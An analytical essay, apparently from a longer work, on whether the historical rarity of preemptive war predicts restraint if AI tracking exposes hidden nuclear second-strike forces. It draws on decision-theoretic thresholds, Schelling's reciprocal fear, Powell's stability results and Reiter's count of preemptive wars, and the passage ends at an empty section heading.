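# Whether the historical rarity of preemption predicts restraint if AI exposes second-strike forces

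## First strikes, hidden nuclear forces and the question in dispute

Nuclear deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The threat is credible only if enough of those weapons would survive the attack. Nuclear weapons that could survive and be used to retaliate are called a second-strike force. The large nuclear powers protect these weapons partly by hiding them in submarines and, in Russia and China, on trucks that carry missiles between concealed spots.

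No nuclear-armed state has ever launched a nuclear strike to disarm another, and leaders have almost never started a war because they feared being attacked first. Advances in AI have raised the question of whether this restraint would last if AI could find hidden nuclear weapons. Some analysts think the record suggests that leaders would continue to hold back. Others think it proves little, because no leader has yet had a near-certain chance of success.

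### The vocabulary of striking first

Preemption means striking first in the belief that an enemy attack is imminent. A preventive strike comes earlier, when no attack is imminent but the attacker expects the enemy to be more dangerous later. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force by Karl Mueller and colleagues, uses two Israeli attacks as standard examples. Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt was preemptive because Israel believed that Egypt was about to attack. Its 1981 bombing of Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear site, was preventive because it was meant to forestall a more distant danger. The political scientist Jack Levy distinguished the two in 2011 by what leaders want. Leaders who preempt do not want war but feel they have no choice, while those who strike preventively want a war now to avoid a worse one later. Official usage is often looser. The US National Security Strategy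 of 2002 used "preemption" for attacks on threats that were not yet imminent.

Counterforce means attacks on an enemy's nuclear weapons and their command systems, as opposed to its cities. A disarming strike, which strategists also call a "splendid first strike", is a first strike meant to destroy all, or nearly all, of an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them. In the Atlantic Council's *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* (2023), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press object that people often treat counterforce and disarming strikes as the same thing, since a state might hit military targets to punish or coerce. For example, a single warhead fired at one missile base as a warning would be a counterforce attack but not a disarming strike.

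Damage limitation means destroying enough enemy weapons to reduce retaliation, without expecting to prevent it. Against an enemy with 300 nuclear weapons, an attacker attempting a disarming strike tries to destroy all 300, while one attempting damage limitation tries to destroy most of them and accepts that a few will get through. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described a long dispute over whether damage limitation makes sense. By his account, most academics see little use in destroying 90 percent of Russian or Chinese weapons, because the other 10 percent would still devastate the United States. US government policy has long rested on the opposite view, that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Which view is right affects how reliably AI would have to locate enemy weapons before a leader felt tempted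 to strike first.

These terms overlap because some describe a motive and others a target or an aim. A disarming strike can be preemptive, preventive, or neither, as when a state attacks simply because it sees a chance to dominate a rival.

### How nuclear weapons survive an attack

In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), Lieber and Press list three ways to protect nuclear weapons: hardening them, concealing them, and having many of them. Each kind of nuclear force relies on a different mix of the three.

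A silo is a reinforced underground launch tube. Silos' locations are known, so they rely on strength and numbers to survive, and an attacker needs something close to a direct hit to destroy one. In 1985 a warhead from an American missile submarine had only about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo; Lieber and Press put the 2017 figure at about 90 percent. Destroying every silo is still difficult. If each warhead has a 90 percent chance and succeeds or fails independently, two warheads per silo give a 99 percent chance of destroying any given silo, but only about a 13 percent chance of destroying all 200 in a field. With three warheads per silo, the chance of destroying them all rises to about 82 percent. Silos are also protected by launch on warning, which means firing missiles after sensors detect an incoming attack but before it lands. A land-based missile takes roughly half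 an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China, and silo missiles can be launched faster than any others.

Bombers are easy to destroy on the ground, and the locations of their main airfields are well known. They survive by taking off on warning or by scattering beforehand to many airfields.

A mobile launcher is a vehicle that carries and fires a ballistic missile and survives by moving and hiding. Crews conceal it under netting or bridges or in tunnels, and they drive in short bursts, at night or under cloud. The vehicle is easy to destroy once an attacker knows where it is. An attacker who knows only its rough location can still bombard the whole area with nuclear warheads, so the launcher's safety depends on how large that area is. On open ground, a launcher that can drive twice as far before the warheads arrive makes the attacker cover four times the area, so a faster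 truck can help the defender.

A missile submarine carries nuclear ballistic missiles and survives by staying undetected. Seawater blocks radar, so searchers rely mainly on sound, and modern boats are so quiet that they have sometimes collided underwater. Britain relies on submarines alone for its nuclear force. One boat can carry as many as 200 warheads, by Winter-Levy's figure, so an attacker who misses a single boat has probably failed. Submarines have this protection only while they are at sea. Peck (2026), in *US Navy fears ballistic missile subs can be hit by drones, anti-tank rockets*, reported that the US Navy is looking for better ways to guard its missile submarines and the shore bases that support them.

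Hiding therefore matters far more for submarines and mobile launchers than for silos, whose locations enemies already know. A submarine loses almost all its protection if an enemy can find it and track it until a weapon arrives. A nuclear force is exposed if an enemy can locate its hidden weapons well enough to attack them.

AI could help to expose a hidden nuclear force by sorting and combining data. As Winter-Levy pointed out, the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can digest. States can also train software to recognise launchers from pictures of the ones that China parades through Beijing. Even without an exact position, an attacker that can narrow the search area needs fewer warheads per target. At sea, software might detect a submarine by combining faint traces from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellite radar, none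 of which would be convincing alone. The target state can respond with decoys and jamming, and according to Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026), physics keeps the seas "far from transparent" for now. The dispute over restraint assumes that the search succeeds.

### Why leaders have held back

Both camps accept that no disarming strike has happened. They disagree about the reason.

On the restraint view, leaders held back even when enemy forces were vulnerable, for reasons that better tracking would not change. The usual starting point is the late 1940s, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study in the Pentagon's public reading room, gives several explanations for why Washington did not exploit its monopoly, the most important probably being a strong moral aversion to starting wars. Winter-Levy adds that American leaders doubted the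 public would tolerate such an attack and did not want to fight another war or be called the aggressor. In a parallel from conventional war, Israel decided against a preemptive attack on Egypt in October 1973 because, in RAND's reading, the political drawbacks outweighed even considerable military advantages. Later in the Cold War, the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol, and it still did not strike.

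The argument also has a psychological side. Lalwani asked listeners to 80,000 Hours to imagine telling a president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president might not believe it. A president who did would still have to order the launch of hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons on a plan that nobody could have tested. This is a persuasive forecast, but it is awkward support for the restraint view. A leader who refuses because the plan might fail is refusing because of uncertainty, and the other camp says certainty is what leaders have lacked all along. The restraint view differs from that camp's position in its moral and political reasons.

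The opposing view, or opportunity view, is that leaders held back because success was never near certain. Govind Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that counterforce strikes do not happen because a truly successful one is nearly impossible. The attacker must find and sink every submarine within minutes, catch every mobile launcher, and hit every silo before its missile leaves. It must also outrun or confuse the enemy's warning system and shoot down whatever survives. Lieber and Press, in the journal *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, date the stalemate between the superpowers to the mid-1960s. Winter-Levy says that American tracking of Soviet submarines never came close to making a disarming strike possible. When a leader turns down a hopeless attack, outsiders cannot tell whether the reason was moral or practical. If every leader so far has faced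 poor odds, there is no historical example of how leaders act when an attack is likely to succeed.

Pimpale goes further and argues that the obstacles were cost, not physics. The paper forecasts that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build. A state with a large lead could then afford the satellites, underwater drones and interceptors that were once too expensive.

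Supporters of the opportunity view can also answer the moral argument. Cold War missiles were inaccurate, so planners gave them very large warheads and expected the fallout from even a perfect strike to kill tens of millions of people. Accurate missiles could destroy the same targets with small warheads and little fallout. Pimpale, drawing on Lieber and Press, puts the possible toll in the tens of thousands, which is within the range of wars that states have been willing to start. If revulsion at mass slaughter held leaders back, technology could weaken that revulsion along with the uncertainty. How much is hard to say, because the argument assumes that a leader's reluctance depends on the expected number of deaths. Leaders who are reluctant to use nuclear weapons whatever the toll would find a less deadly strike only a little easier to order.

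To make their case from history, supporters of the restraint view therefore need an example of a leader who believed a strike would very likely succeed and still decided against it. Showing that the enemy's weapons were in fact vulnerable is not enough, because the test depends on how the leader judged the odds.

### Who would strike, and when

Arguments about restraint usually concern whether the state with the better sensors would use its advantage. That state can wait, but its rival may not feel able to. A government that thinks its arsenal is exposed comes under use-it-or-lose-it pressure, the incentive to launch weapons early because the enemy may otherwise destroy them. It could fire first without expecting victory if it thought waiting was worse. Moral aversion to aggression would restrain it less, since it would see itself as the victim.

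Government Executive (2018) reported that a series of RAND workshops had concluded that even a modest improvement in a state's ability to combine data about enemy missiles might make its rival feel much less secure, and might lead that rival to consider more weapons or even a first strike. Chinese military researchers now voice the same fear about the United States, according to *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026), which summarised a *New York Times* review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. In one study, two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that AI could shorten American nuclear decision-making from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. China has about 620 warheads, while the United States and Russia each deploy roughly 1,800. It has built about 320 silos in its northern deserts, and in July 2026 it tested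 a long-range missile from a submarine.

So far, China has responded to its vulnerability by building up and dispersing its nuclear forces. An exposed state has other choices short of attack, including launch on warning and giving lower-ranking officers the authority to fire. Both make it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation, but they also make accidental war more likely. Winter-Levy noted that software that gets more out of existing data is not visible, unlike new sensors in the ocean. A government could therefore be exposed without knowing it, or be badly frightened of exposure when its forces are secure.

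It also matters whether the decision comes in peacetime or in a crisis. In peacetime a leader compares a strike with continued peace, and only a preventive motive or plain opportunism could favour the strike. In a crisis the alternative may be getting hit first, and a strike to avoid that is preemptive. However, the stronger side's chance of success is likely to be best in peacetime, when it has the least reason to strike. Mobile launchers disperse when a state raises its alert level, and a state at the edge of war is readier to attack the satellites watching them.

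The rarity of preemptive war is evidence about how both weak and strong states behave in crises, although the combatants in the few preemptive wars used conventional weapons. The absence of any disarming nuclear strike is mainly evidence about how the stronger side behaves.

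## When striking first would look better than waiting

A leader considering a first strike in a crisis has to compare the risk of an enemy attack after waiting with the risk of retaliation after striking. Simple algebra puts both risks on one scale and separates the quantities that better tracking would change from those it would not.

### The fearful leader's rule

Continued peace counts as zero, and anything worse counts as a loss. The attack fear, q, is the leader's estimate of the chance that the enemy will strike first if the leader waits. If that attack would do damage A, waiting has an expected loss of qA.

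The success probability, s, is the chance, again in the leader's judgement, that a first strike leaves no retaliation. If the strike fails, the enemy's surviving weapons do damage D, so the expected loss from retaliation is (1 − s)D. The leader also pays costs, C, even when the strike succeeds. These include the deaths of enemy civilians, fallout, worldwide condemnation and the leader's own conscience. A fearful leader therefore prefers to strike when

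qA > (1 − s)D + C

Suppose an enemy first strike and retaliation after a failed strike would be equally bad, so A = D. The table shows how likely an enemy attack must seem for striking first to look better than waiting.

| Success probability (s) | C = 0 | C = 0.05D | C = 0.20D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 55% | 70% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 6% | 21% |
| 1.00 | 0% | 5% | 20% |

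If C is zero, a leader who gives a strike a 90 percent chance of success will prefer to strike once they put the chance of being attacked above 10 percent. If they give the strike a 99 percent chance of success, the threshold falls to 1 percent, and almost any serious crisis could produce that much suspicion. If C is a twentieth of D, the thresholds rise to 15 and 6 percent.

The reasons for holding back also change as s rises. With C at 0.05D and s at 0.5, the risk of retaliation accounts for 50 of the 55 percentage points in the threshold. At s = 0.99 the threshold is only 6 points, of which the risk of retaliation accounts for 1 and C for 5. As s approaches 1, restraint depends almost entirely on C, so the restraint view holds only if C is large. On the opportunity view, nobody knows how large C is, because the risk of retaliation has always been enough to stop a strike.

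Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, derived the same kind of threshold in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). His "critical risk" is the loss from striking first divided by the loss from being struck first, both measured against peace. The rule above splits his strike-first loss into the risk of retaliation and C. Ellsberg warned that if one side's retaliatory force is very vulnerable, the other side's critical risk can fall so low that a strike looks like a rational response to ambiguous signals, which every warning system produces from time to time. His remedy was to protect the weapons in submarines, hardened sites or mobile launchers. If they were so well protected that striking first was no better than being struck, a leader would wait even if certain of an attack.

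Assuming that A equals D often makes waiting look better than it is. A strike that fails to disarm the enemy still destroys many weapons, so D may be much smaller than A. If a failed strike left the enemy able to do a fifth as much damage as it could by attacking first, then with s = 0.90 and C = 0 the threshold would be 2 percent instead of 10. Even a leader who was sure of some retaliation would prefer to strike once they put the chance of an enemy attack above 20 percent, which is the reasoning behind damage limitation.

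Peace may also be worth less than the rule assumes. Ellsberg listed several things that could make it look worse, including defeat in a limited war, the loss of allies and uprisings at home. Suppose holding back means accepting a defeat equivalent to a loss of 0.05D. With s = 0.99 and C = 0.05D, the threshold then drops from 6 percent to about 1 percent. A leader who is losing a conventional war may therefore prefer to strike even if they think a nuclear attack is very unlikely.

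Some of the harm from a nuclear war would fall on a country whoever started it. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, modelled the race to build artificial general intelligence and found that a catastrophe that would hit both racers alike does not affect the decision to move first, however large it is. In a nuclear crisis, shared harm can still favour waiting, because waiting may lead to peace. If q is the probability the leader assigns to an enemy strike after waiting, a harm X that follows any nuclear war adds (1 − q)X to the case for waiting. This is nearly all of X when the leader expects peace, and zero when the leader is certain that the enemy is about to fire. Tan's racers are close to the second situation, since each assumes the other is already racing.

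### The opportunist's rule

A leader with no fear of attack may still want to disarm a rival. Let V be the gain from doing so, such as a free hand in a disputed region or the end of a long-term threat. An opportunist strikes when

sV > (1 − s)D + C

This rule does not include the fear of attack, so reassuring the leader about the enemy's intentions does not change the result. The decision depends on how the prize compares with the damage from retaliation. With C at 0.05D, V must exceed D when s is 0.50, about 17 percent of D when s is 0.90, and about 6 percent of D when s is 0.99. Since D could mean the loss of many cities, even 6 percent of it is enormous harm, and few political prizes are worth that much. An opportunist therefore needs high odds and either a very large prize or little concern about C.

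A leader gains most from striking first when they expect the rival to become more dangerous, which is the preventive motive. In *Arms Diffusion and War*, Bas and Coe (2012) modelled two states bargaining while a new military technology spreads. War is more likely in their model when the expected shift in power is large, likely and lasting, and when the states think a later war is probable anyway. Because the states act on expectations, one may attack to prevent a shift that would never have come, or fail to prevent a real shift because it expected the shift to take longer.

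A leader who both fears attack and sees a prize in striking first strikes when qA + sV exceeds (1 − s)D + C. With s = 0.90, C = 0.05D and A = D, a prize (V) worth a tenth of D lowers the perceived chance of attack (q) needed to justify a strike from 15 percent to 6 percent. The prize alone would not justify a strike in peacetime, but it makes a crisis considerably more dangerous.

### Why near-certainty is hard to reach

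Suppose an enemy's hidden force consists of 100 mobile launchers and 10 missile submarines, and each attack on one of these 110 targets succeeds or fails independently. If the attacker is 99 percent reliable against each target, the chance of destroying all of them is 0.99 to the 110th power, or 33 percent. The attacker would miss about one target on average, and the enemy would still have something to retaliate with two times out of three. Reliability of 99.9 percent raises the chance of complete success to 90 percent. To reach 99 percent, the attacker could fail only about once in 11,000 attempts.

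Each attempt requires four steps. The attacker has to find the target, identify it correctly, follow it until a weapon arrives, and deliver a weapon that works. For an attempt to be 99 percent reliable, each step must succeed about 99.75 percent of the time. The hardest targets also have the most effect on the result. If reliability is 99.9 percent against the launchers but only 95 percent against the ten submarines, the chance of destroying everything falls to 54 percent, and the submarines account for almost all of the shortfall.

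The value of s can be somewhat higher than these figures, which give the chance of destroying every target. A surviving crew might never receive an order to fire, and missile defences might stop a few warheads.

An attacker can reduce independent failures by sending several warheads to each target, as it would against silos. Extra warheads do not help with an error that affects many targets at once. Suppose the tracking software has never encountered a certain type of decoy and classifies every one as a real launcher. The attacker would waste all the warheads it sent to the decoys, while the real launchers were elsewhere. A 5 percent chance of one such error caps s at 95 percent. An attacker with 99.9 percent reliability against each of the 110 targets would then have an 85 percent chance of complete success instead of 90.

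In the fearful leader's rule, a 5 percent chance of shared error and a moral cost of 0.05D each raise the threshold by about five points. However, the chance of error raises the threshold only if the leader knows about it. Suppose advisers overlook the decoy problem and report a 99 percent chance of success when the true figure is about 94 percent. With C at 0.05D, the leader will strike once they put the chance of being attacked at 6 percent, while a better-informed leader would wait until 11 percent. Exercises against the attacker's own decoys would not reveal the mistake, because they can't include a trick that only the enemy knows about.

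### Schelling's reciprocal fear

So far q has been a fixed number, but an enemy's readiness to attack depends partly on what the enemy fears. The economist Thomas Schelling, who shaped much of early nuclear strategy, took up this problem in a RAND paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which is also a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition). His example is a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. Each may still shoot, because the other might shoot first, or might think he is about to be shot.

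Schelling tried to model how two rational players' fears of surprise attack could feed on each other until one of them attacks. In his first attempt, which failed, he gave each side a value of 1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for being surprised, and 0 if both attack together. He then added some chance that each side attacks when it should not, through madness, accident or misjudging its interests, and assumed that both sides know these chances.

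If each side has a 20 percent chance of attacking by mistake, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.40, so both wait and their fear does not grow. If one side's chance is 80 percent, the other does better by attacking, and the first side expects this and attacks too. With these payoffs, war becomes certain once the chance passes 50 percent. Below that, the only danger is the original chance of a mistaken attack. Worrying about what the other side thinks one thinks adds nothing, because either the basic danger is enough to make one side attack or both sides can see that it is not.

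Fear spirals when it changes the probability that someone attacks instead of leading to a clear decision. A nervous burglar is more likely to pull the trigger by accident, which makes the householder more nervous, and so on. Schelling found the same pattern in a committee that votes on whether to attack. If members need different amounts of alarm to favour war, and attendance varies, the chance of a majority for attack rises steadily with the perceived danger.

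Warning systems can produce the spiral even when a single rational leader is in charge. In Schelling's example, a system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane. For a given budget, making one error rarer makes the other more common. A leader who grows more afraid will reasonably accept weaker evidence of an attack, which raises the chance of launching on a false alarm. The enemy then has more to fear and may accept weaker evidence too.

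Suppose, for illustration, that each side has a 2 percent chance of attacking for reasons of its own, and that every percentage point of fear that the other will attack adds half a point to its chance of attacking by mistake. Each side's total chance of attacking then settles at 4 percent. If every point of fear adds nine-tenths of a point, the total settles at 20 percent, which is above the thresholds of 15 and 6 percent worked out earlier. If it adds a full point, the total never settles. Exposure would make each point of fear add more, because a state whose weapons might not survive loses more by missing an attack and so has more reason to accept weak evidence of one.

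Both sides would gain from an agreement to wait for better evidence. Schelling saw little chance of enforcing one, since neither side could check what instructions the other had given for interpreting its radar screens. He suggested changing the forces instead. In one of his examples, a state believes its rival has a 60 percent chance of attacking irrationally. If the state can achieve surprise, attacking is worth 0.20 to it and waiting is worth 0.12, so it attacks. The rival anticipates this, and both end up with zero. If the state cannot achieve surprise, waiting is worth 0.08 and attacking is worth nothing, so it waits, and both are better off.

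A state in that position should therefore reduce its own ability to launch a surprise attack, provided that the rival can see it do so. Schelling compared this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. This advice is hard to follow when the ability to surprise lies in software, because a rival cannot watch anyone dismantle it.

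*The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, a set of UMBC course notes, measures instability by multiplying together what each side would lose by waiting to strike second. If only one side gains by going first, the product is zero, so the notes class the years of American nuclear monopoly as stable. This is a fair measure of mutual fear, but it leaves out the state that attacks because it sees an opportunity, and that state's odds are best when its rival cannot threaten a first strike. AI tracking might expose only one side's forces, a situation that can score zero on this measure and still tempt the stronger side to strike first.

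### When a first-strike advantage does not lead to war

The political scientist Robert Powell studied games between nuclear powers that would each rather strike first than be struck, even though a successful first strike would still bring devastating retaliation. *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (Powell 1989) identifies four general conditions under which these crises are completely stable. His book chapter *Stability and the lack of control* (2009) puts the probability of a general nuclear exchange between two superpowers at zero in every game that meets the conditions. *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (1987) instead examines how two states bargain under mutual assured destruction when neither is sure of the other's resolve.

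The reasoning is simplest when the two states act in turn, know each other's preferences and can end the crisis by backing down. Each state would strike only if it expected the other to strike. But each would rather lose the dispute than fight a nuclear war, even one it started, so it would back down before striking. Because both states can work this out, neither expects an attack that it would need to preempt.

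Powell then extended the analysis to more than two powers. With M powers, the crisis remains completely stable if each would need to put the chance of war above (M − 1)/M before striking. This threshold is 67 percent for three powers and 89 percent for nine. The rough intuition is that if three powers share the same accurate beliefs and one of them must fire first, they cannot all think it more than two-thirds likely that somebody else will. At least one therefore has too little reason to strike, and once it drops out, the same argument applies to those that remain.

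When second-strike forces are secure, the threshold for striking is close to 100 percent, and three powers easily meet Powell's condition. When forces are exposed, the thresholds in the table fall to 15 or 6 percent, far below the 67 percent the condition requires. Powell proved that his condition is sufficient for stability, so failing to meet it removes the guarantee of stability but does not mean war is likely. His assumption that retaliation follows even a successful strike would also fail if tracking became good enough. The theorem is therefore much less reassuring about exposed forces than about the secure forces of the past.

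Small changes to the model can also overturn its result. Bracken and Shubik (1993), in *Crisis stability games*, solved two richer versions of an escalation model and found that the solution could switch from holding back to preemption, depending on the structure of the game and the values assigned to the outcomes. Wagner (1991), in *Nuclear Deterrence, Counterforce Strategies, and the Incentive to Strike First*, modelled states with incomplete information about their opponents and concluded that threatening counterforce attacks can be rational. In his account, counterforce weapons are meant to persuade an adversary that there is some chance of a last-resort attack, even if the attacker could never be confident of success. A state that uses its tracking advantage this way gains bargaining power by making its rival more afraid of an attack, but that fear also makes the rival more likely to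 fire.

### How a first-strike advantage affects bargaining

Another body of theory concerns why states fight at all. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon pointed out that wars keep happening even though they are costly. Because fighting destroys things both sides value, there should be some settlement that both prefer to war.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 1, which they can divide. State 1 would win a war with probability 0.5, and war would do 0.15 worth of damage to each side. State 1 will accept any share above 0.35, because fighting is worth 0.5 minus 0.15 to it. State 2 will concede any share up to 0.65. Any division that gives State 1 between 0.35 and 0.65 is better for both than war.

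Now suppose that State 1 wins with probability 0.6 if it attacks first, but only 0.4 if State 2 does, and that each state still loses 0.15 by fighting. State 1 can get 0.45 by attacking, so it will accept nothing less. State 2 can also get 0.45 by attacking, so it will concede no more than 0.55. The range of acceptable settlements shrinks from 0.30 to 0.10. If the probabilities were 0.8 and 0.2, State 1 would demand at least 0.65 and State 2 would offer at most 0.35, so no settlement would satisfy both.

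In general, the bargaining range disappears when the advantage of going first exceeds the combined costs of war. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* argues that preemptive wars are rare because first-strike advantages seldom outweigh the costs of fighting. Smaller advantages still narrow the range, leaving less room for misjudgement, so they can contribute to wars that begin for other reasons.

This explanation supports neither side of the dispute about restraint. If preemptive wars are rare because attackers stood to lose too much, the record is evidence about those expected losses, which exposure would change. A disarming strike that is likely to succeed offers the attacker a great advantage with much smaller expected losses. The victim's losses would still be enormous, so an exposed state would give up a great deal to avoid attack. A settlement may therefore still be possible, though it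 would heavily favor the state able to strike.

Making such a settlement last is harder. Powell (2006) showed that preventive wars and preemptive attacks both arise from what he called a commitment problem, in which states cannot bind themselves to keep a bargain once they would gain by breaking it. An exposed state that gives up territory is still exposed afterward and may face a new demand. The stronger state cannot be sure its rival won't use the time to build better hiding places. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this argument to advanced AI that could undermine second-strike forces. It adds that an agreement holds only if breaking it has severe consequences, and that international condemnation has been a weak check.

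### Firing, dispersing or conceding

An exposed state can apply the fearful leader's rule to itself. Against a stronger enemy, its first strike's probability of success is close to zero. If retaliation would be as bad as the attack it fears, so that A = D, the threshold is 100 percent even before it counts C. Firing first would bring on the disaster it wants to avoid. An enemy strike that used small warheads on remote bases might even do less damage than retaliation against cities, which would make waiting better still.

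Firing makes more sense if it would greatly weaken the coming attack, or if the state regards losing its arsenal as a catastrophe in itself because that would leave it at the enemy's mercy. If that made A twice as large as D, the threshold would be about 50 percent. Few peacetime worries reach that level, but a radar screen showing incoming missiles might. Use-it-or-lose-it pressure therefore mainly pushes states to launch on warning, and to do so on weaker evidence, which is the danger in Schelling's seagull example.

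Dispersing is safer, because it lowers the enemy's chance of success without threatening anyone. If the exposed state doubles its hidden targets from 110 to 220, an attacker with 99.9 percent reliability against each target has an 80 percent chance of destroying them all, down from 90 percent. With C at 0.05D, the attacker's threshold rises from about 15 percent to about 25 percent. Schelling concluded from this kind of arithmetic that an arms control limit on the number of missiles can make surprise attack more attractive, because the attacker has fewer to destroy.

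Dispersing forces during a crisis is dangerous because it can look like preparation for war. In the example, the move is worthwhile unless it raises the probability the enemy assigns to being attacked by more than ten percentage points. The kind of weapon also matters. Ellsberg argued that a proposal to place unprotected American missiles in Europe could backfire. The missiles would barely weaken a well-planned Soviet attack, since the Soviet Union could destroy them on the ground, but they would make an American first strike much more damaging. Soviet leaders would then have more to fear from waiting and would need less evidence before attacking. He preferred measures that helped weapons survive without making them much more useful for a first strike.

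Popular accounts of nuclear crises tend to neglect that states can concede or avoid the quarrel. In *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, Trager (2024) found in a formal model that incentives to strike first with nuclear weapons sharply reduce the chance of conventional war, because states take more care not to start a small war when they know how easily it could turn nuclear. Exposing second-strike forces might therefore make crises rarer but each one more dangerous, and the number of wars could fall while the risk of a catastrophic one rose.

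In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (2019), Baliga and Sjöström found that aggression by one side encourages aggression by the other when moving first brings a large advantage and conflict does little harm. Otherwise, aggression tends to make the opponent back down. Better tracking would increase the first-mover advantage, and accurate, low-fallout weapons would reduce the harm of conflict to the attacker. Both changes would move the situation towards one in which threats provoke threats, although nuclear war would have to become far less destructive than it is now before its harm could be called small.

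A state may also act before its forces are exposed. In Bas and Coe's model, war can break out when neither side yet has the new technology, especially if one side is more likely to get it and both expect war when that happens. A government that expects to lose its second-strike force in five years has a motive for preventive war today, while it can still retaliate and its rival still takes its demands seriously.

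### Whether leaders think this way

Heads of government are unlikely to write down q and s during a crisis. The figures would be guesses, and people under stress are bad at judging small probabilities. Fearon's survey of explanations for war begins with the possibility that biases and pathologies lead leaders to neglect the costs of war.

Ellsberg anticipated the complaint and admitted that his framework could not supply answers, calling it, at most, "a machine for asking useful questions". He observed that officials who rejected such frameworks as too simplistic went on to make decisions with much cruder models that they never spelled out. An adviser who tells a president to act because the enemy's submarines are vulnerable is also making unstated assumptions about the risk of retaliation and the danger of waiting.

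This reply holds for the direction of the effects but not for the exact thresholds. A higher chance of success makes a strike more tempting as long as leaders care about retaliation to some degree, but predicting that a particular leader would strike when he puts the chance of being attacked at 6 percent requires consistent preferences that nobody has measured. Dropping the assumption of rationality doesn't improve the outlook, since Schelling's nervous players fell into the spiral that his calculating ones avoided.

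Leaders may also depart from the rule in a way that favours peace, by holding back even when the calculation favours a strike. Schelling noted that a householder would be calmer if he knew that a burglar's ammunition might be wet or that the burglar might have forgotten to load his gun. Similarly, rivals who believe that a leader might hold back fear attack less and so have less reason to fire themselves. A long record of restraint could therefore help to sustain restraint, provided that leaders still regarded it as a guide to behaviour after the odds of a successful strike had changed.

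A deeper disagreement concerns C, because the rule assumes that a large enough danger can outweigh moral revulsion. For a leader who would refuse to order a nuclear first strike under any circumstances, C has no finite value, and no improvement in tracking could make a strike attractive. Most leaders have never had to find out whether they would always refuse, and a refusal that seems absolute in peacetime may weaken if they believe their own country will otherwise be destroyed.

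## How rare preemptive war has been and what rarity can prove

The claim that leaders almost never strike first out of fear rests largely on *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), an article by the political scientist Dan Reiter. Cold War strategists often thought that in a crisis, a small incident could push two frightened states into a war that neither wanted. Reiter tested this idea against the wars between states since 1815. He counted a war as preemptive only if the attacker acted mainly because it expected to be attacked soon. RAND lists the three that met his test: the First World War, China's attack on United Nations forces in Korea in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt and Syria in 1967.

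In July 1914 Germany's generals thought they could beat France or Russia, but not both at once. Russia mobilised more slowly, so they planned to defeat France before Russia was ready, and every day of Russian preparation made waiting look worse. In 1950 China feared that American troops advancing towards its border at the Yalu River would turn on China next. It attacked them even though the United States had nuclear weapons and China did not, so fear can lead even the weaker side to fire first. In 1967 Egypt had closed the Strait of Tiran, Israel's outlet to the Red Sea, and Israel could not keep its reservists away from their jobs for long without risking economic collapse.

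*The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (Lindley 2006) uses a standard database of 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997, each with more than a thousand battle casualties. The three preemptive wars are just under 4 percent of that total.

### Why preemption is rare

Reiter argues that preemption is rare partly because leaders know that a crisis can create pressure to strike first, and they use diplomacy to stay out of wars they do not want. Governments that plan an attack also usually hide their plans, so the victim rarely learns enough in time to preempt.

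Some obstacles to preemption, including concealment, have nothing to do with restraint. Richard Betts (2003) argued in *A History of Thankfully Lost Opportunities* that preemption makes sense only if a government has reliable intelligence that an attack is coming and if striking first would reduce the damage. Those conditions are seldom met. An enemy mobilising to attack looks much like an enemy taking precautions because it is nervous too. Betts also pointed to many occasions when preemption would have been justified but did not happen. For example, American forces could reasonably have attacked the Japanese aircraft carriers on their way to Pearl Harbor, but did not because they had not detected the ships, rather than out of scruple.

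AI that could locate hidden missiles would mainly affect Betts's condition about damage, because it would let a state destroy weapons that would otherwise have hit the attacker. It might also help with intelligence by detecting launchers as they left their garages. That would give early warning of enemy preparations, but it could not show whether the enemy meant to attack or was just afraid.

Sometimes a state that expects an attack is better off letting the enemy strike first. *Historical Trends on Preemption* explains that attackers suffer heavier losses when terrain or weapons favour the defender. Two equally matched states would then each prefer that the other strike first, so neither would have a reason to preempt. But this restrains leaders only if they believe it. According to RAND, Europe's armies before 1914 almost universally believed that attackers had the advantage, even though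 barbed wire and machine guns favoured defenders. The most destructive war on Reiter's list therefore began when leaders thought that striking first would give them an advantage. This fits the opportunity view, though one war is weak evidence.

The explanation that best supports the restraint view is that attacking first does political damage. A state that does so may get a reputation for recklessness, lose allies and drive other countries to unite against it. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow, whose work RAND summarises, found that Germany had good reason to fight Russia well before 1914 but that domestic pressures and worries about its reputation made this difficult. These concerns delayed Germany's war but did not prevent it. Political damage is part of C in the fearful leader's rule, and better tracking would not remove it.

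### Disputes over the count

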